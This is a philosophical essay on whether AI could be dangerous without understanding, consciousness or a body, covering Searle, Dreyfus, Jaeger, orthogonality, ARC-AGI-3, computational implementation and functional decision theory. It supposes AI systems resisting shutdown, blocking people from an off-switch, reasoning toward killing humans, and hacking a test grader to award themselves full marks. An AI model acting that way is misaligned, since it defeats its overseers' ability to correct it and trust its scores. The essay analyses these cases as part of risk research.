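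From 1965, Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, argued that formal rules for manipulating symbols cannot capture key features of human mental life. Other critics hold that competence requires a living body. MIRI admits that it cannot rule out a link between competence and consciousness. Nobody knows what problem consciousness evolved to solve, or whether it is a side effect of something else, so a machine might need it to plan and model other minds as well as people do. In that case premise 1 would be close to the truth, though for a reason Searle did not give. Unconscious machines would be safe because they would not be good enough at anything that mattered. But a conscious machine could still be dangerous, and Searle always allowed that someone might build one.

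The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists programs that have beaten the world chess champion, controlled vehicles, won a television quiz, and passed exams for entry to law and other professions. People had thought these activities required understanding. Either they do not, and a program can be quite competent without understanding, or the programs do understand something, and the Chinese room argument leads to a false conclusion. Neither possibility supports inferring safety from a lack of understanding. It is still unclear whether the abilities that Bostrom's argument needs, such as carrying out long plans against opposition in unfamiliar surroundings, are of the same kind. Success at chess is poor evidence on this question, because a chess program never has to discover the rules.

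### What consciousness would change

If a dangerous machine turned out to be conscious, the precautions against it might stay much the same. MIRI draws a comparison with bears, whose behavior people can predict without knowing whether they are conscious. Learning that bears are conscious would change how people ought to treat them, but it would not obviously change the safety advice for hikers. Similarly, whether Deep Blue enjoys winning is a question about its welfare, separate from whether a person can beat it at chess.

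In agent-foundations terms, consciousness would affect the choice of a utility function. The designers have to decide which outcomes are good, and if the machine can suffer, its suffering is part of the outcome. A utility function that left it out would be badly specified, like the one that left out the town. In their legal proposal, Arbel and colleagues say that if AI systems had minds, that would be an additional reason to treat them as legal persons, separate from the practical reason of controlling what they do.

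Protecting people and treating the system well can still conflict in practice. Shutting a system down, penalising it, or running thousands of copies through unpleasant tests might make people safer but might also wrong the system if it has experiences. On the other hand, if people are as ready to see a mind in a computer as O'Gorman believes, they might hesitate to switch off a dangerous machine that feels nothing.

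Behaviour is also a much worse guide to whether a machine can suffer than to whether it is dangerous. Chalmers could define intelligence by outputs because he was asking what machines will do to the world, but nobody can settle by definition whether a machine is in pain. On Searle's view, an artificial brain with the right causal powers would be conscious, while a computer program that behaved identically would not. The two would be equally dangerous, but only the brain could suffer, and nobody could tell them apart by testing their behaviour.

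## Can a machine that is not alive and has no body be a capable agent?

Searle's critics replied that a program that plans well enough can do harm, whatever goes on inside it. Some philosophers and biologists doubt that a program could plan that well. They think that coping with an unfamiliar world requires understanding, a body or life, and that a program has none of these. The reply to Searle does not answer them, because it assumes the planning ability they doubt a program could have.

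### Know-how and the frame problem

Hubert Dreyfus made the case most fully in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Early AI researchers hoped to write down what people know as facts and rules. Dreyfus replied that most of it is know-how, which people acquire by living among others and moving about in a body. Someone talking to a stranger stands at the right distance without consulting a rule, and probably couldn't state one. A rule would not be enough, because somebody has to judge when it applies, and a second rule for making that judgement would need a third.

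Schank's restaurant program, which Searle criticized, shows the difficulty. It has general information about ordering, eating and paying, but not the fact that a customer who storms out is still wearing his shoes. A programmer could add that fact, but would then also have to add that he is still wearing his watch and that the table is still there after he leaves. People can answer questions about all of these without having learned each answer separately.

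John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original *frame problem* in 1969. A robot that reasons in formal logic about moving a box needs to know that the box is now somewhere else, but also that the walls are still the same colour and the door is still shut. McCarthy and Hayes wanted to avoid writing a separate axiom for everything an action leaves unchanged. Logicians have since found workable solutions to that version. Philosophers now use the name for the broader problem of how a system picks out the few facts that matter at a given moment from all those it could consider. It can't check each one for relevance, because that would mean considering them all.

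Dreyfus mainly criticized AI systems built on hand-written rules. A modern language model learns from examples, and it can usually infer that a customer in a story still has his shoes on, even if the story doesn't mention them. His argument therefore needs reworking before it applies to systems that learn.

### Small worlds and large ones

Later critics rework it with a distinction they trace to the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 work on decision theory. In a *small world*, someone has listed the options and possible outcomes in advance, and every problem is well defined. In a *large world*, nobody has such a list, and an agent has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it.

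The warehouse robot's table described a small world, with two routes, two sensor readings and four policies. Taking the short route only when the sensor read "dry" came out best, at 7.84. Now suppose that on one day in fifty, whatever the state of the floor, somebody leaves a ladder across the short route, and that hitting it costs 300. The sensor reads "dry" 74% of the time, so the policy is really worth

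$$0.98 \times 7.84 + 0.02 \times \big(0.74 \times (-300) + 0.26 \times 4\big) \approx 3.26,$$

which is less than the 4 the robot would get by always going the long way round. Nothing in the original table could have revealed this, because nobody had thought of ladders.

AIXI's list is much longer, because it includes every program that could be its environment. But each of those programs sends observations and rewards in a format fixed beforehand, so by this definition AIXI still operates in a small world. Demski and Garrabrant's robot Emmy does not, because it is too small to store even one complete hypothesis about its surroundings. Agent-foundations researchers therefore already recognise a similar problem, but they hope to solve it mathematically, whereas the critics think no algorithm can solve it.

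### Jaeger's three differences

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, gives the fullest version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He lists seven marks of general intelligence: reasoning, problem solving, learning, common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent knowledge. He thinks researchers can properly formalise only the first three. He argues that the other four depend on three features that organisms have and algorithms lack.

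Organisms make themselves, a process biologists call *autopoiesis*. A cell builds proteins, fats and other large molecules from what it takes in. Those molecules fold and assemble correctly only because the cell keeps its interior within narrow chemical limits. It does this by controlling what crosses its membrane, and the membrane and its pumps are made of the molecules the cell built. A candle flame also sustains itself for a while, but it doesn't make the parts that keep it going.

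Jaeger derives goals from this circle. A cell has to keep working or it falls apart, so staying alive is its first goal, which nobody gave it. A bacterium that swims towards food is acting on its own behalf, though it has no nervous system or intentions. (He admits exceptions to self-preservation, such as animals that die for their relatives.) An algorithm's goals, by contrast, always come from outside. Even a language model trained on a vast range of text has a task that people chose, such as completing phrases. It does nothing to keep itself in existence, and its owner can erase it and reload it unchanged.

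Jaeger grants that a computer can simulate self-making. John von Neumann designed self-reproducing patterns on a grid, and later researchers wrote programs whose operations rewrite their own rules. But he says that AI developers don't use anything like this, and he doubts that such a simulation would be alive.

This is because of Jaeger's second difference, which he calls *embodiment*. Engineers deliberately separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell the two are inseparable. The genome specifies the enzymes, and the enzymes read and copy the genome, as if the tape in a Turing machine had to produce its own reading head. The genome doesn't encode everything the enzymes need, because they fold by physical processes in conditions that the whole cell maintains. Jaeger thinks that putting a program in a robot doesn't remove this difference, since somebody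 else still has to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

That may be a real difference between robots and cells, but it doesn't obviously limit what a robot can do. Someone with an artificial hand can pick a lock with it, even though she didn't grow it and may not know how it works. Jaeger concludes that, for the foreseeable future, algorithms will rely on people to mediate their effects on the world. He may be right, but once someone has connected a program to a power station, nobody has to approve each action.

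The third difference is that organisms live in a large world and algorithms in a small one. Jaeger thinks an algorithm's world consists of its code, its data and the computer it runs on, all in an explicit format. It can't step outside that format to check whether the problem is badly framed. He therefore considers it extremely unlikely that an autonomous AI with bad goals will escape its computing environment, and he wants people to worry about the harm narrow AI does now. If anyone ever builds a general intelligence, he expects it to come from a biology laboratory.

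### The engine block and the coconut

The argument that algorithms can't leave their small worlds comes mostly from an earlier paper, *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022). It starts from *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what surroundings offer an agent, good or bad. A step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. An object affords different things to agents with different aims. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and an engine block can be a tractor chassis, a paperweight, or a tool for cracking coconuts.

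Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
2. No use follows logically from another, so knowing that an engine block holds down paper tells you nothing about coconuts.
3. An algorithm can find only what follows from the categories and rules it started with.
4. So an algorithm cannot discover a use that its makers did not, at least implicitly, provide for.

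Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it is using as a paperweight. If the robot moves at random, it may bump into a corner of the block and register "hard and sharp". But it doesn't know that this observation will help and that "slides to the left" will not. Nor can it tell whether it is getting closer, because the first useful steps bring no partial success. They conclude that the robot will succeed only by luck, unless its program already contains the facts from which the answer follows.

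The argument depends mostly on step 3, and step 3 depends on what counts as a starting category. A program with no concept of a nutcracker may still represent shapes, weights and forces. If it can predict what happens when a shell hits a heavy corner, it can find the new use by simulating actions. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could deduce the answer from facts about sharp corners and breakable things, but they say this would not count as discovering an affordance. They may be right about novelty, but the program would still be able to open the coconut.

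They also consider the objection that deep learning finds patterns nobody programmed, and answer that people still choose the data and the measure of success, so the categories are there implicitly. This is true, but it makes the limit much looser, because the text and images people have produced already contain a great deal of information about hard corners and most other things.

In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter objects to another claim, that nothing an AI system does comes from the history of its internal organisation. The commenter thinks that last phrase is an obscure way of saying "memory", which language models have in their trained weights and in the text they are working on. This is a good answer to the claim that such systems merely react to their inputs, but it doesn't show that they have a body that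 makes itself.

Roli and colleagues do have some evidence from artificial life, a field that tries to evolve digital organisms. In a simulation called Avida, the organisms evolved into parasites and predators, but Roli and colleagues report that such simulations always eventually stop growing more complex. They attribute this to the fixed list of possibilities that the programmers supplied. But the simulated worlds were also very simple, so the result may be weak evidence about a system that learns from the real world.

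### A regress about relevance

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) restates the frame problem for all living things. John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist and co-author, uses *relevance realization* for the process of picking out what matters, which turns an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. What matters depends on the creature as well as its surroundings. A paramecium has to drill through water as if it were syrup, while a porpoise hardly notices that water is thick.

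Jaeger and colleagues' argument against algorithms is a regress. To search for a solution, a program needs a set of possibilities to search. Choosing that set means deciding what is relevant, which is another search and needs its own set. Rules of thumb don't help, because the program must first recognise which kind of situation it is in. Jaeger and colleagues infer that organisms, which do manage to act, aren't using an algorithm.

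But a regress like this stops once something sorts the relevant from the irrelevant without first deciding how to sort. Jaeger's own example is a bacterium, whose evolved mechanisms distinguish food from poison. Training can give a network a comparable mechanism. Jaeger would reply that the bacterium builds its own receptors and the network doesn't, but that difference doesn't show that the network sorts any worse.

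Jaeger and colleagues also concede that algorithms can mimic relevance realization in part, and claim only that they will never mimic all of it. Matt Segall, who reviewed their paper, does not accept the sharp line between organisms and everything else. In *Evolution as Cosmic Cognition* (Segall 2024), a conversation with Richard Watson, he agrees that biological organisation is a matter of degree, which would allow a machine to have some of it.

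### Borrowed goals and ill-defined problems

These papers support two conclusions that matter very differently for safety. One is that machines have no goals of their own, and the other is that they can't handle ill-defined problems. When it is correct to say that a machine has a goal at all is a separate question.

The first conclusion doesn't reduce the worry about AI. Soares and Fallenstein's cancer-curing system has a goal that people gave it and stated badly. Jaeger says machines have no drive to preserve themselves, but they don't need one to resist being shut down, because, as Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. An AI able to choose its own goals would also be worrying. Roli and colleagues say that it would by definition not be aligned with our goals, and that people might not be able to control it.

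The second conclusion would weaken the worry. A machine that resists people over a long period has to deal with moves that nobody listed, because its opponents will invent some. If it can't, the remaining failures are like the one with the robot and the ladder. They can be expensive, but engineers can find and fix them.

Roli and colleagues argue that some abilities are beyond any algorithm, but they do not show that a dangerous machine would need those abilities. They compare their result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and point out that mathematicians still use number theory for most problems, because the statements it cannot prove or disprove rarely come up in practice. They also allow that AI systems may acquire impressive and quite general abilities.

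### Two senses of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that machines may become very capable, but they think the usual argument for danger trades on an ambiguity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set it out as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*.)
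3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

In the first premise, they say, "intelligence" means *general* intelligence, the human kind but more of it. In the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goal one has. Each premise is true in its own sense, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the senses differ. If both premises use the same sense, one of them becomes doubtful. People with general intelligence reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. A purely instrumental system, such as a chess program, has no information about anything beyond the board and seems to threaten nobody.

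Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. They then imagine a superhuman Go program. Those who fear AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

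The example of the general counts against the critics who use it. She gives up a battle to win the war, so however much she takes into account, she is still serving a goal she hasn't questioned. Asking whether the war was just would be a different kind of thinking. A machine might be very good at the first kind without being moved by the second, and the risk argument requires only the first.

Häggström makes a similar reply. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, treats all intelligence as instrumental until someone shows him a clear exception. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal. But it would need a standard for judging the alternatives, and the only one it has is its current goal. Let $U_c$ count paperclips and $U_e$ measure the health of ecosystems. A paperclip maximiser wondering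 whether to switch from the first to the second compares

$$E[U_c \mid \text{keep}] \quad \text{with} \quad E[U_c \mid \text{switch}].$$

$U_e$ appears on neither side, and keeping the goal will usually produce more paperclips. There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation, and offers $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The maximiser switches, for the sake of the paperclips. (He notes that this seems to fail for an agent using functional decision theory, which its designers intended partly to resist blackmail.)

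Häggström also argues that the Go program could know that killing people causes suffering and still not care. This knowledge would stop it only if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if discovering them makes the agent act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström doubts that they are all true. But he admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

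The LessWrong post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, which invited criticism of the paper, interpreted the orthogonality thesis as saying that an AI cannot even consider certain moral claims. One commenter replied that this is a misreading, since an agent can consider a claim without being moved by it. Another pointed out that people are generally intelligent and have still spent decades pursuing goals as different as proving Fermat's last theorem and reaching nirvana.

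A third commenter offered AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, as a counterexample, because it is superintelligent and never revises its goal. The reply was that AIXI-tl can't reason about its goals at all, so it doesn't show that a system could reason about its goals and leave them unchanged. The reply is correct, but it implies that broad competence doesn't require such reasoning, at least in theory. AIXI-tl needs far too much computation to be built, so it remains open whether a practical system could be broadly competent without reasoning about its goals.

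Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly, but they don't think it would be superintelligence. Their view is also hard to reconcile with Jaeger's. They expect a truly general AI to rethink a bad goal, while he thinks an algorithm can never choose its goals, so a reader can't consistently find both views reassuring.

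### A test without instructions

Jaeger's claim about competence is partly testable, and the benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) comes close to testing it. It consists of turn-based puzzles on a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colours. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by experiment what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score is based on how many actions the player takes compared with how many people needed on their first attempt, so trying everything scores badly.

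People can solve all the puzzles, whereas the leading AI systems of March 2026 scored below 1%. A low score on a new test doesn't show that no algorithm could do better, though it looked like good evidence for Jaeger. The foundation's first set of puzzles, from 2019, also looked very hard for machines. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of them, and by 2024 the best competition entry solved 53.5%. The foundation credits later models, which reason step by step before they answer, with some real ability to handle tasks they haven't seen. Jaeger's 2023 paper came out before those models.

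A system cannot get a good score by blind luck, which Roli and colleagues thought was the only way the coconut robot could succeed. The designers ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they beat no level after the introductory one. They also required each puzzle to differ from the others and from existing video games. To score well, a system has to work out an unstated goal in an unfamiliar setting, which is close to what the critics say no algorithm can do.

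A critic can answer that the grid is still a small world, because its designers chose the colours, the few possible actions and the winning condition, even if they didn't explain them to the player. Training can also inflate a score. On the foundation's earlier puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the right code for the colours although the prompt never mentioned it, which suggests that it had seen many such puzzles during training.

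An imaginary case outside any grid shows what would matter for safety. Suppose an agent taking a hacking test finds that the computer marking the test is easier to break into than the target, so it breaks into that computer and gives itself full marks.

Müller and Cannon asked how an instrumental system could step outside its frame. This agent would step outside the frame its testers had set, but only to get a better score, and it would never have to question its goal. Breaking into a system also means finding a use for it that its makers didn't intend, much like discovering that an engine block can crack coconuts. Still, computers are the environment best suited to an algorithm, and such an agent might be relying on methods from its training.

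In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation itself argues that the models of early 2026 can automate work only where they already know enough about the field and their answers can be checked exactly. This limit would not have surprised Dreyfus, since we can check whether code runs, but nobody has a rule for telling which research findings are worth having.

The history of the earlier puzzles gives reason not to assume that such a limit will last. It is also unclear how much safety the limit provides. An agent with poor judgement about research might still be good at breaking into computers, where it can tell at once whether an attempt has worked. Anyone who relies on machines being incompetent therefore has to say which abilities a dangerous machine would need.

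## Is there a fact about which program a machine runs?

The Chinese room argument and Jaeger's contrast between organisms and algorithms both assume that a computer runs a program. Searle later decided that he should not have assumed this. In his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argued that a machine runs a program only for someone who interprets it as doing so.

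If he is right, the same goes for the formal agent, since someone has to interpret some of a machine's voltages as observations and others as actions. This doesn't change how dangerous the machine is, but it is a problem for functional decision theory (FDT), because an agent that follows FDT has to know which other systems run the same procedure.

### Searle's wall

Alan Turing defined a computing machine by what it does to symbols. It can change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, or move along its tape. The symbols in a laptop are just voltages that engineers have agreed to count as 0s or 1s. Other physical systems can play the same role, and the philosopher Ned Block described logic gates that use cats, mice and cheese.

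Searle rejected the comparison that defenders of AI make between computers and carburettors, which can also be made from more than one material. He argued that a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, so nobody could make one out of pigeons, whereas a computer only needs parts that somebody can label with 0s and 1s, and people can label anything that way. He concluded that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same form as the program.

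Searle expected that a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the wall, but he thought a deeper problem would remain, because being a symbol is not a physical property like having mass. People might find objects in nature that are shaped like chairs, but nothing functions as a chair until somebody uses it or regards it as one. In the same way, scientists might find a pattern in the brain that matches a program, but it would be a computation only for someone who interpreted it as one. Searle had already used the Chinese room to argue that symbols alone don't determine what they mean, and he now added that physical facts alone don't determine what counts as a symbol.

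Searle was criticizing the theory that the brain is a computer, and the difficulty he saw was that a brain has no user to interpret it. He saw no such difficulty with ordinary computers, because people use them.

### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam had published a more detailed argument in 1988. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs it and replies. A *finite-state automaton* is a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose one alternates between two states, A and B, and somebody watches a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity constantly change the rock slightly, so it is never in the same total state twice. The observer labels all the rock's states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and all its other states "B". The rock has then gone through ABABABA, as the automaton does. The same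 method works for a longer program, with more labels.

Chalmers replies that the rock has matched only one run of the automaton. To implement the automaton, it would also have to behave correctly in circumstances that didn't arise. If each rule has the form $(I, S) \to (S', O)$, meaning "on input $I$ in state $S$, go to state $S'$ and give output $O$", Chalmers requires a mapping $f$ from the physical system to the automaton such that, for every rule,

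$$f(s) = S,\; f(i) = I \;\Longrightarrow\; f(s') = S',\; f(o) = O,$$

where $s$ and $i$ are the system's physical state and input, and $s'$ and $o$ are the state and output they cause. The arrow stands for a reliable causal connection, and it has to hold even for rules that never came into play.

The rock fails this test because it might have entered a state that nobody had labelled if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03. The wall fails too, because WordStar has a rule for every key, including the keys nobody pressed, and nothing in the wall would respond to those keys.

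Chalmers then finds that his own condition is too weak. Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime before outputting 0. We add two parts to the simple machine: a recorder that keeps every input, and a dial that stays wherever it is set. We can then label each recorded history with the state the prime-tester would have reached. By the definition above, the simple machine now implements the prime-tester, although it never checks whether a number is prime.

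To avoid this, Chalmers divides the automaton's state into parts, $[S^1, S^2, \dots, S^n]$, like the cells of a computer's memory, and requires a separate region of the physical system for each part. This requirement is much harder to satisfy by clever labelling. Even Mark Bishop, a computer scientist who opposes Chalmers on machine consciousness, agrees. In *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain* (2009), he reports that imitating even a trivial automaton in this way would soon take more physical states than there are atoms in the universe.

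### One gate, two functions

Chalmers's condition excludes rocks and walls, but it can still allow more than one program for the same machine. Bishop's example is a logic gate with two inputs, whose output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are. The gate computes AND if an engineer counts 5 volts as "1", and OR if the engineer counts 0 volts as "1".

| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | If 5 volts means 1 | If 0 volts means 1 |
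|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 and 5 | 0 | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 and 0 | 0 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If 5 volts means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is, so the gate computes OR. Chalmers's condition doesn't determine which one it computes, because the gate responds reliably to all four pairs of inputs and both columns describe its responses correctly.

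The same relabelling works for a whole circuit. AND gates become OR gates and vice versa, while NOT gates stay the same. Some circuits still compute the same function after every 0 and 1 is swapped, such as a full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carry. Bishop accepts that a more complex system allows fewer consistent readings, but he insists that what it computes always depends on which voltage counts as 1. Shagrir, a philosopher of computing, makes a related argument that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once.

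Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, thinks Searle has noticed something important but has described it badly. In Preston's view, what a machine computes depends on whether somebody once assigned 0 and 1 to its states, usually when designing it, and not on what an onlooker now thinks. Preston compares this with money, since a piece of paper is currency because an authorised person gave it that status, and there is an objective answer to whether that happened. If the designers of Bishop's gate chose 5 volts for 1, it is an AND gate. An identical piece of matter found in a meteorite would presumably be neither an AND gate nor an OR gate.

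### What the machine does

Suppose the gate controls a metal press, which comes down when the output is at 5 volts. Two buttons each supply 5 volts to the gate while held, and the operator needs both hands on them to bring the press down. On the AND reading, the gate computes "the press comes down exactly when the left button is pressed and the right button is pressed". On the OR reading, it computes "the press stays up exactly when the left button is free or the right button is free", which is an equivalent rule. On either reading, if an electrician fits the wrong gate, so that one button is enough, the press can crush the operator's free hand.

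Searle's own view supports this conclusion. He argues that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware, so a change of interpretation can't change what the hardware does. He then has to explain why people can say, truthfully, that a key had a certain effect because the computer was running one text editor and not another. Part of his answer is that somebody programmed the machine that way. He also accepts that anyone who knows the pattern in a system can predict its later stages from earlier ones. For protecting people from the machine, such predictions are enough. (Whether a machine's goal also depends on an interpreter is a separate question.)

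Bishop's main concern is consciousness, and here he rejects Chalmers's condition. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (Bishop, 2020) uses a machine that Turing described, whose arm moves between three positions, one step per tick, unless a brake is on. The brake has two settings, so 300 ticks allow $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, sequences of inputs. Once somebody has recorded the brake's settings during a run, only one sequence is left, and a simple counter can match it if each number is labelled with the arm's position at that tick. With a record of everything a robot sensed, a counter or a rock could match the robot's run too. If running the program were enough for the robot to feel something, the rock would have to feel it too, which Bishop considers absurd.

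Chalmers would say that the rock lacks the branches of the program that the robot didn't take. Bishop responded to this in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) and again in the 2009 paper, where he imagines a robot that is looking at a red card and has a circuit that always reports red. An optimising compiler, which translates a program into efficient machine code, may delete the instructions for every other colour because they can never run. Bishop thinks it would be strange if the robot's experience depended on the choice of compiler.

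Whichever of them is right about experience, what a machine would do in situations that don't arise matters for safety. Suppose a robot will block anyone who reaches for its off-switch. If nobody reaches for it today, a counter's states can be matched to the robot's for the whole day, but only the robot would block someone who reached for the switch tomorrow. The formal agent's policy also covers situations that don't arise.

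### A theory that needs the answer

The interpretation of a machine matters more in decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes FDT, under which an agent should choose as if it were choosing for every system that runs its decision procedure. The paper's best-known example is Newcomb's problem. A clear box contains 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box contains either a million dollars or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

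Suppose she makes her prediction by running a copy of the agent's decision procedure. If the procedure outputs "one box", there is a 99% chance that she foresaw it, and if it outputs "both", there is a 1% chance that she filled the opaque box by mistake. The expected winnings in dollars are therefore

$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both: } 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

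*Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the opposite, taking both boxes. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If the probability that it is there is $p$, taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ dollars on average and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$, so taking both is better by 1,000 dollars whatever $p$ is.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, provides a convenient notation for the difference. FDT chooses the act $A$ with the highest value of

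$$\sum_{S} P(S \dagger A)\, U(A, S),$$

where $S$ ranges over the possible states of the world and $U(A, S)$ is the utility of doing $A$ in state $S$. $P(S \dagger A)$ is the probability that $S$ would hold if the agent's procedure were to output $A$ in this situation. CDT replaces it with a probability that reflects only what the agent can causally influence. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) replaces it with the ordinary conditional probability $P(S \mid A)$, so that every correlation counts.

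EDT and FDT agree on Newcomb's problem but disagree on the smoking lesion. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a brain lesion causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking, so smokers get cancer more often. Under EDT, one should not smoke, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion and therefore of cancer. FDT, like CDT, permits smoking, because the lesion does not run anyone's decision procedure and would be there whatever the procedure's output.

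FDT therefore has to separate correlations that depend on the agent's procedure from those that don't. Soares and Levinstein's *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes the first kind as a link between implementations of the same mathematical function, which would all give the same result. But this can guide a choice only if there is a fact about which systems implement the function.

### Two calculators

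MacAskill denies that there is a fact about which program a machine runs. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that always shows the opposite sign, so that 2 + 3 displays "–5". If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the foreign calculator runs a different algorithm, which adds and then reverses the sign. If people there use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and only their notation differs. MacAskill thinks only our interpretation settles which algorithm the foreign calculator runs. The same would then be true of the predictor's computer, so whether FDT recommends taking one box or both would depend on how we interpret the simulation.

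Preston would look at how the foreign manufacturer assigned the symbols. This may work for computers, but a predictor could also be a person who understands the agent well, and nobody assigned 0s and 1s to her neurons.

This form of the problem doesn't arise for exact copies. Two of Bishop's gates compute the same function whether both are AND gates or both are OR gates. If one program runs on two servers with the same hardware, any reading that fits one server also fits the other. The hard cases involve systems that are built differently. As early as 2014, Soares and Fallenstein asked about a twin that runs the agent's algorithm in another programming language.

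Even in those cases, the change of sign seems less damaging than MacAskill suggests. If 2 + 3 were 6, the ordinary calculator would display "6" and the foreign one "–6". Both displays would change, whether or not we call their algorithms the same. Similarly, suppose the predictor decides whether to fill the box by looking at a lamp on her computer. If the agent's procedure gave a different answer, the lamp would change, and so would the contents of the box, whatever we think the lamp means. MacAskill expects this kind of reply and thinks any account of one process depending on another would face the same difficulty. But the main difficulty for the reply is explaining what else would be different if 2 + 3 were 6, not choosing the labels.

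MacAskill also worries that, on most theories of computation, each physical process runs too many programs. If part of the American economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's procedure, an agent following FDT would have to consider how its choice of boxes affects the economy. Chalmers's condition helps because it requires more than a chance resemblance. The economy would also have to respond as the procedure would to inputs that the economy never receives. But if Shagrir is right, a machine that meets this condition could still run more than one program.

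### Predictors who simulate nothing

A predictor doesn't have to run anything like the agent's procedure. MacAskill suggests that Scots might tend to take one box while English people tend to take both, so that she only needs to know where someone comes from. She doesn't have to be very accurate, either. If her accuracy is $q$, one box does better on average when

$$1{,}000{,}000q > 1{,}000{,}000(1 - q) + 1{,}000,$$

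which is true for any $q$ above 0.5005. But FDT would treat nationality as a mere correlation, like the lesion, and recommend both boxes. MacAskill points out that the original intuition in favour of one box had nothing to do with how the predictor worked.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, had suggested in a comment on a draft that FDT's supporters could simply accept this advice. That position is consistent and isn't obviously wrong, since someone who knows she is Scottish won't become less Scottish by taking both boxes. But accepting it weakens the claim that FDT's followers get rich, because they do so only when predictors model them closely.

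MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a lesion and a predictor. Suppose an official looks at a brain scan and fills the box if the scan shows a certain mark. In the first version of the case he just follows a rule, and in later versions he understands more and more about what he is doing. At some point, FDT switches from taking both boxes to taking one. MacAskill's complaint is that a tiny physical change would make the official count as running the agent's procedure when he hadn't before. The switch alone is not a problem, because EDT also switches when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. FDT's supporters could say that the official's dependence on the agent's procedure comes in degrees, but they would then have to explain how to measure it.

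### When a function returns what it does not

Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic decision theorist, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he published part of his report and explained why he thinks the theory is wrong. His most technical objection concerns the supposition on which FDT depends. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so it has only one output for a given input. If that output is "one box", supposing it is "both" is like supposing that 2 + 3 is 6.

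Mathematicians suppose false things in order to derive a contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime and show that there would have to be a larger one. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood by this kind of reasoning. If FDT recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Demski and Garrabrant's agent similarly takes five dollars instead of ten because it reasons from a false assumption about its own choice.

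The agent also cannot simply assign probabilities after supposing the falsehood. It would presumably remain certain of the basic truths of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. Its probabilities would then break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is itself certain. Schwarz also asks whether FDT, if it gave a different answer to one problem, would still give the same answers to others. If not, an agent might make a bad choice in one problem because of the benefits of a different choice in another.

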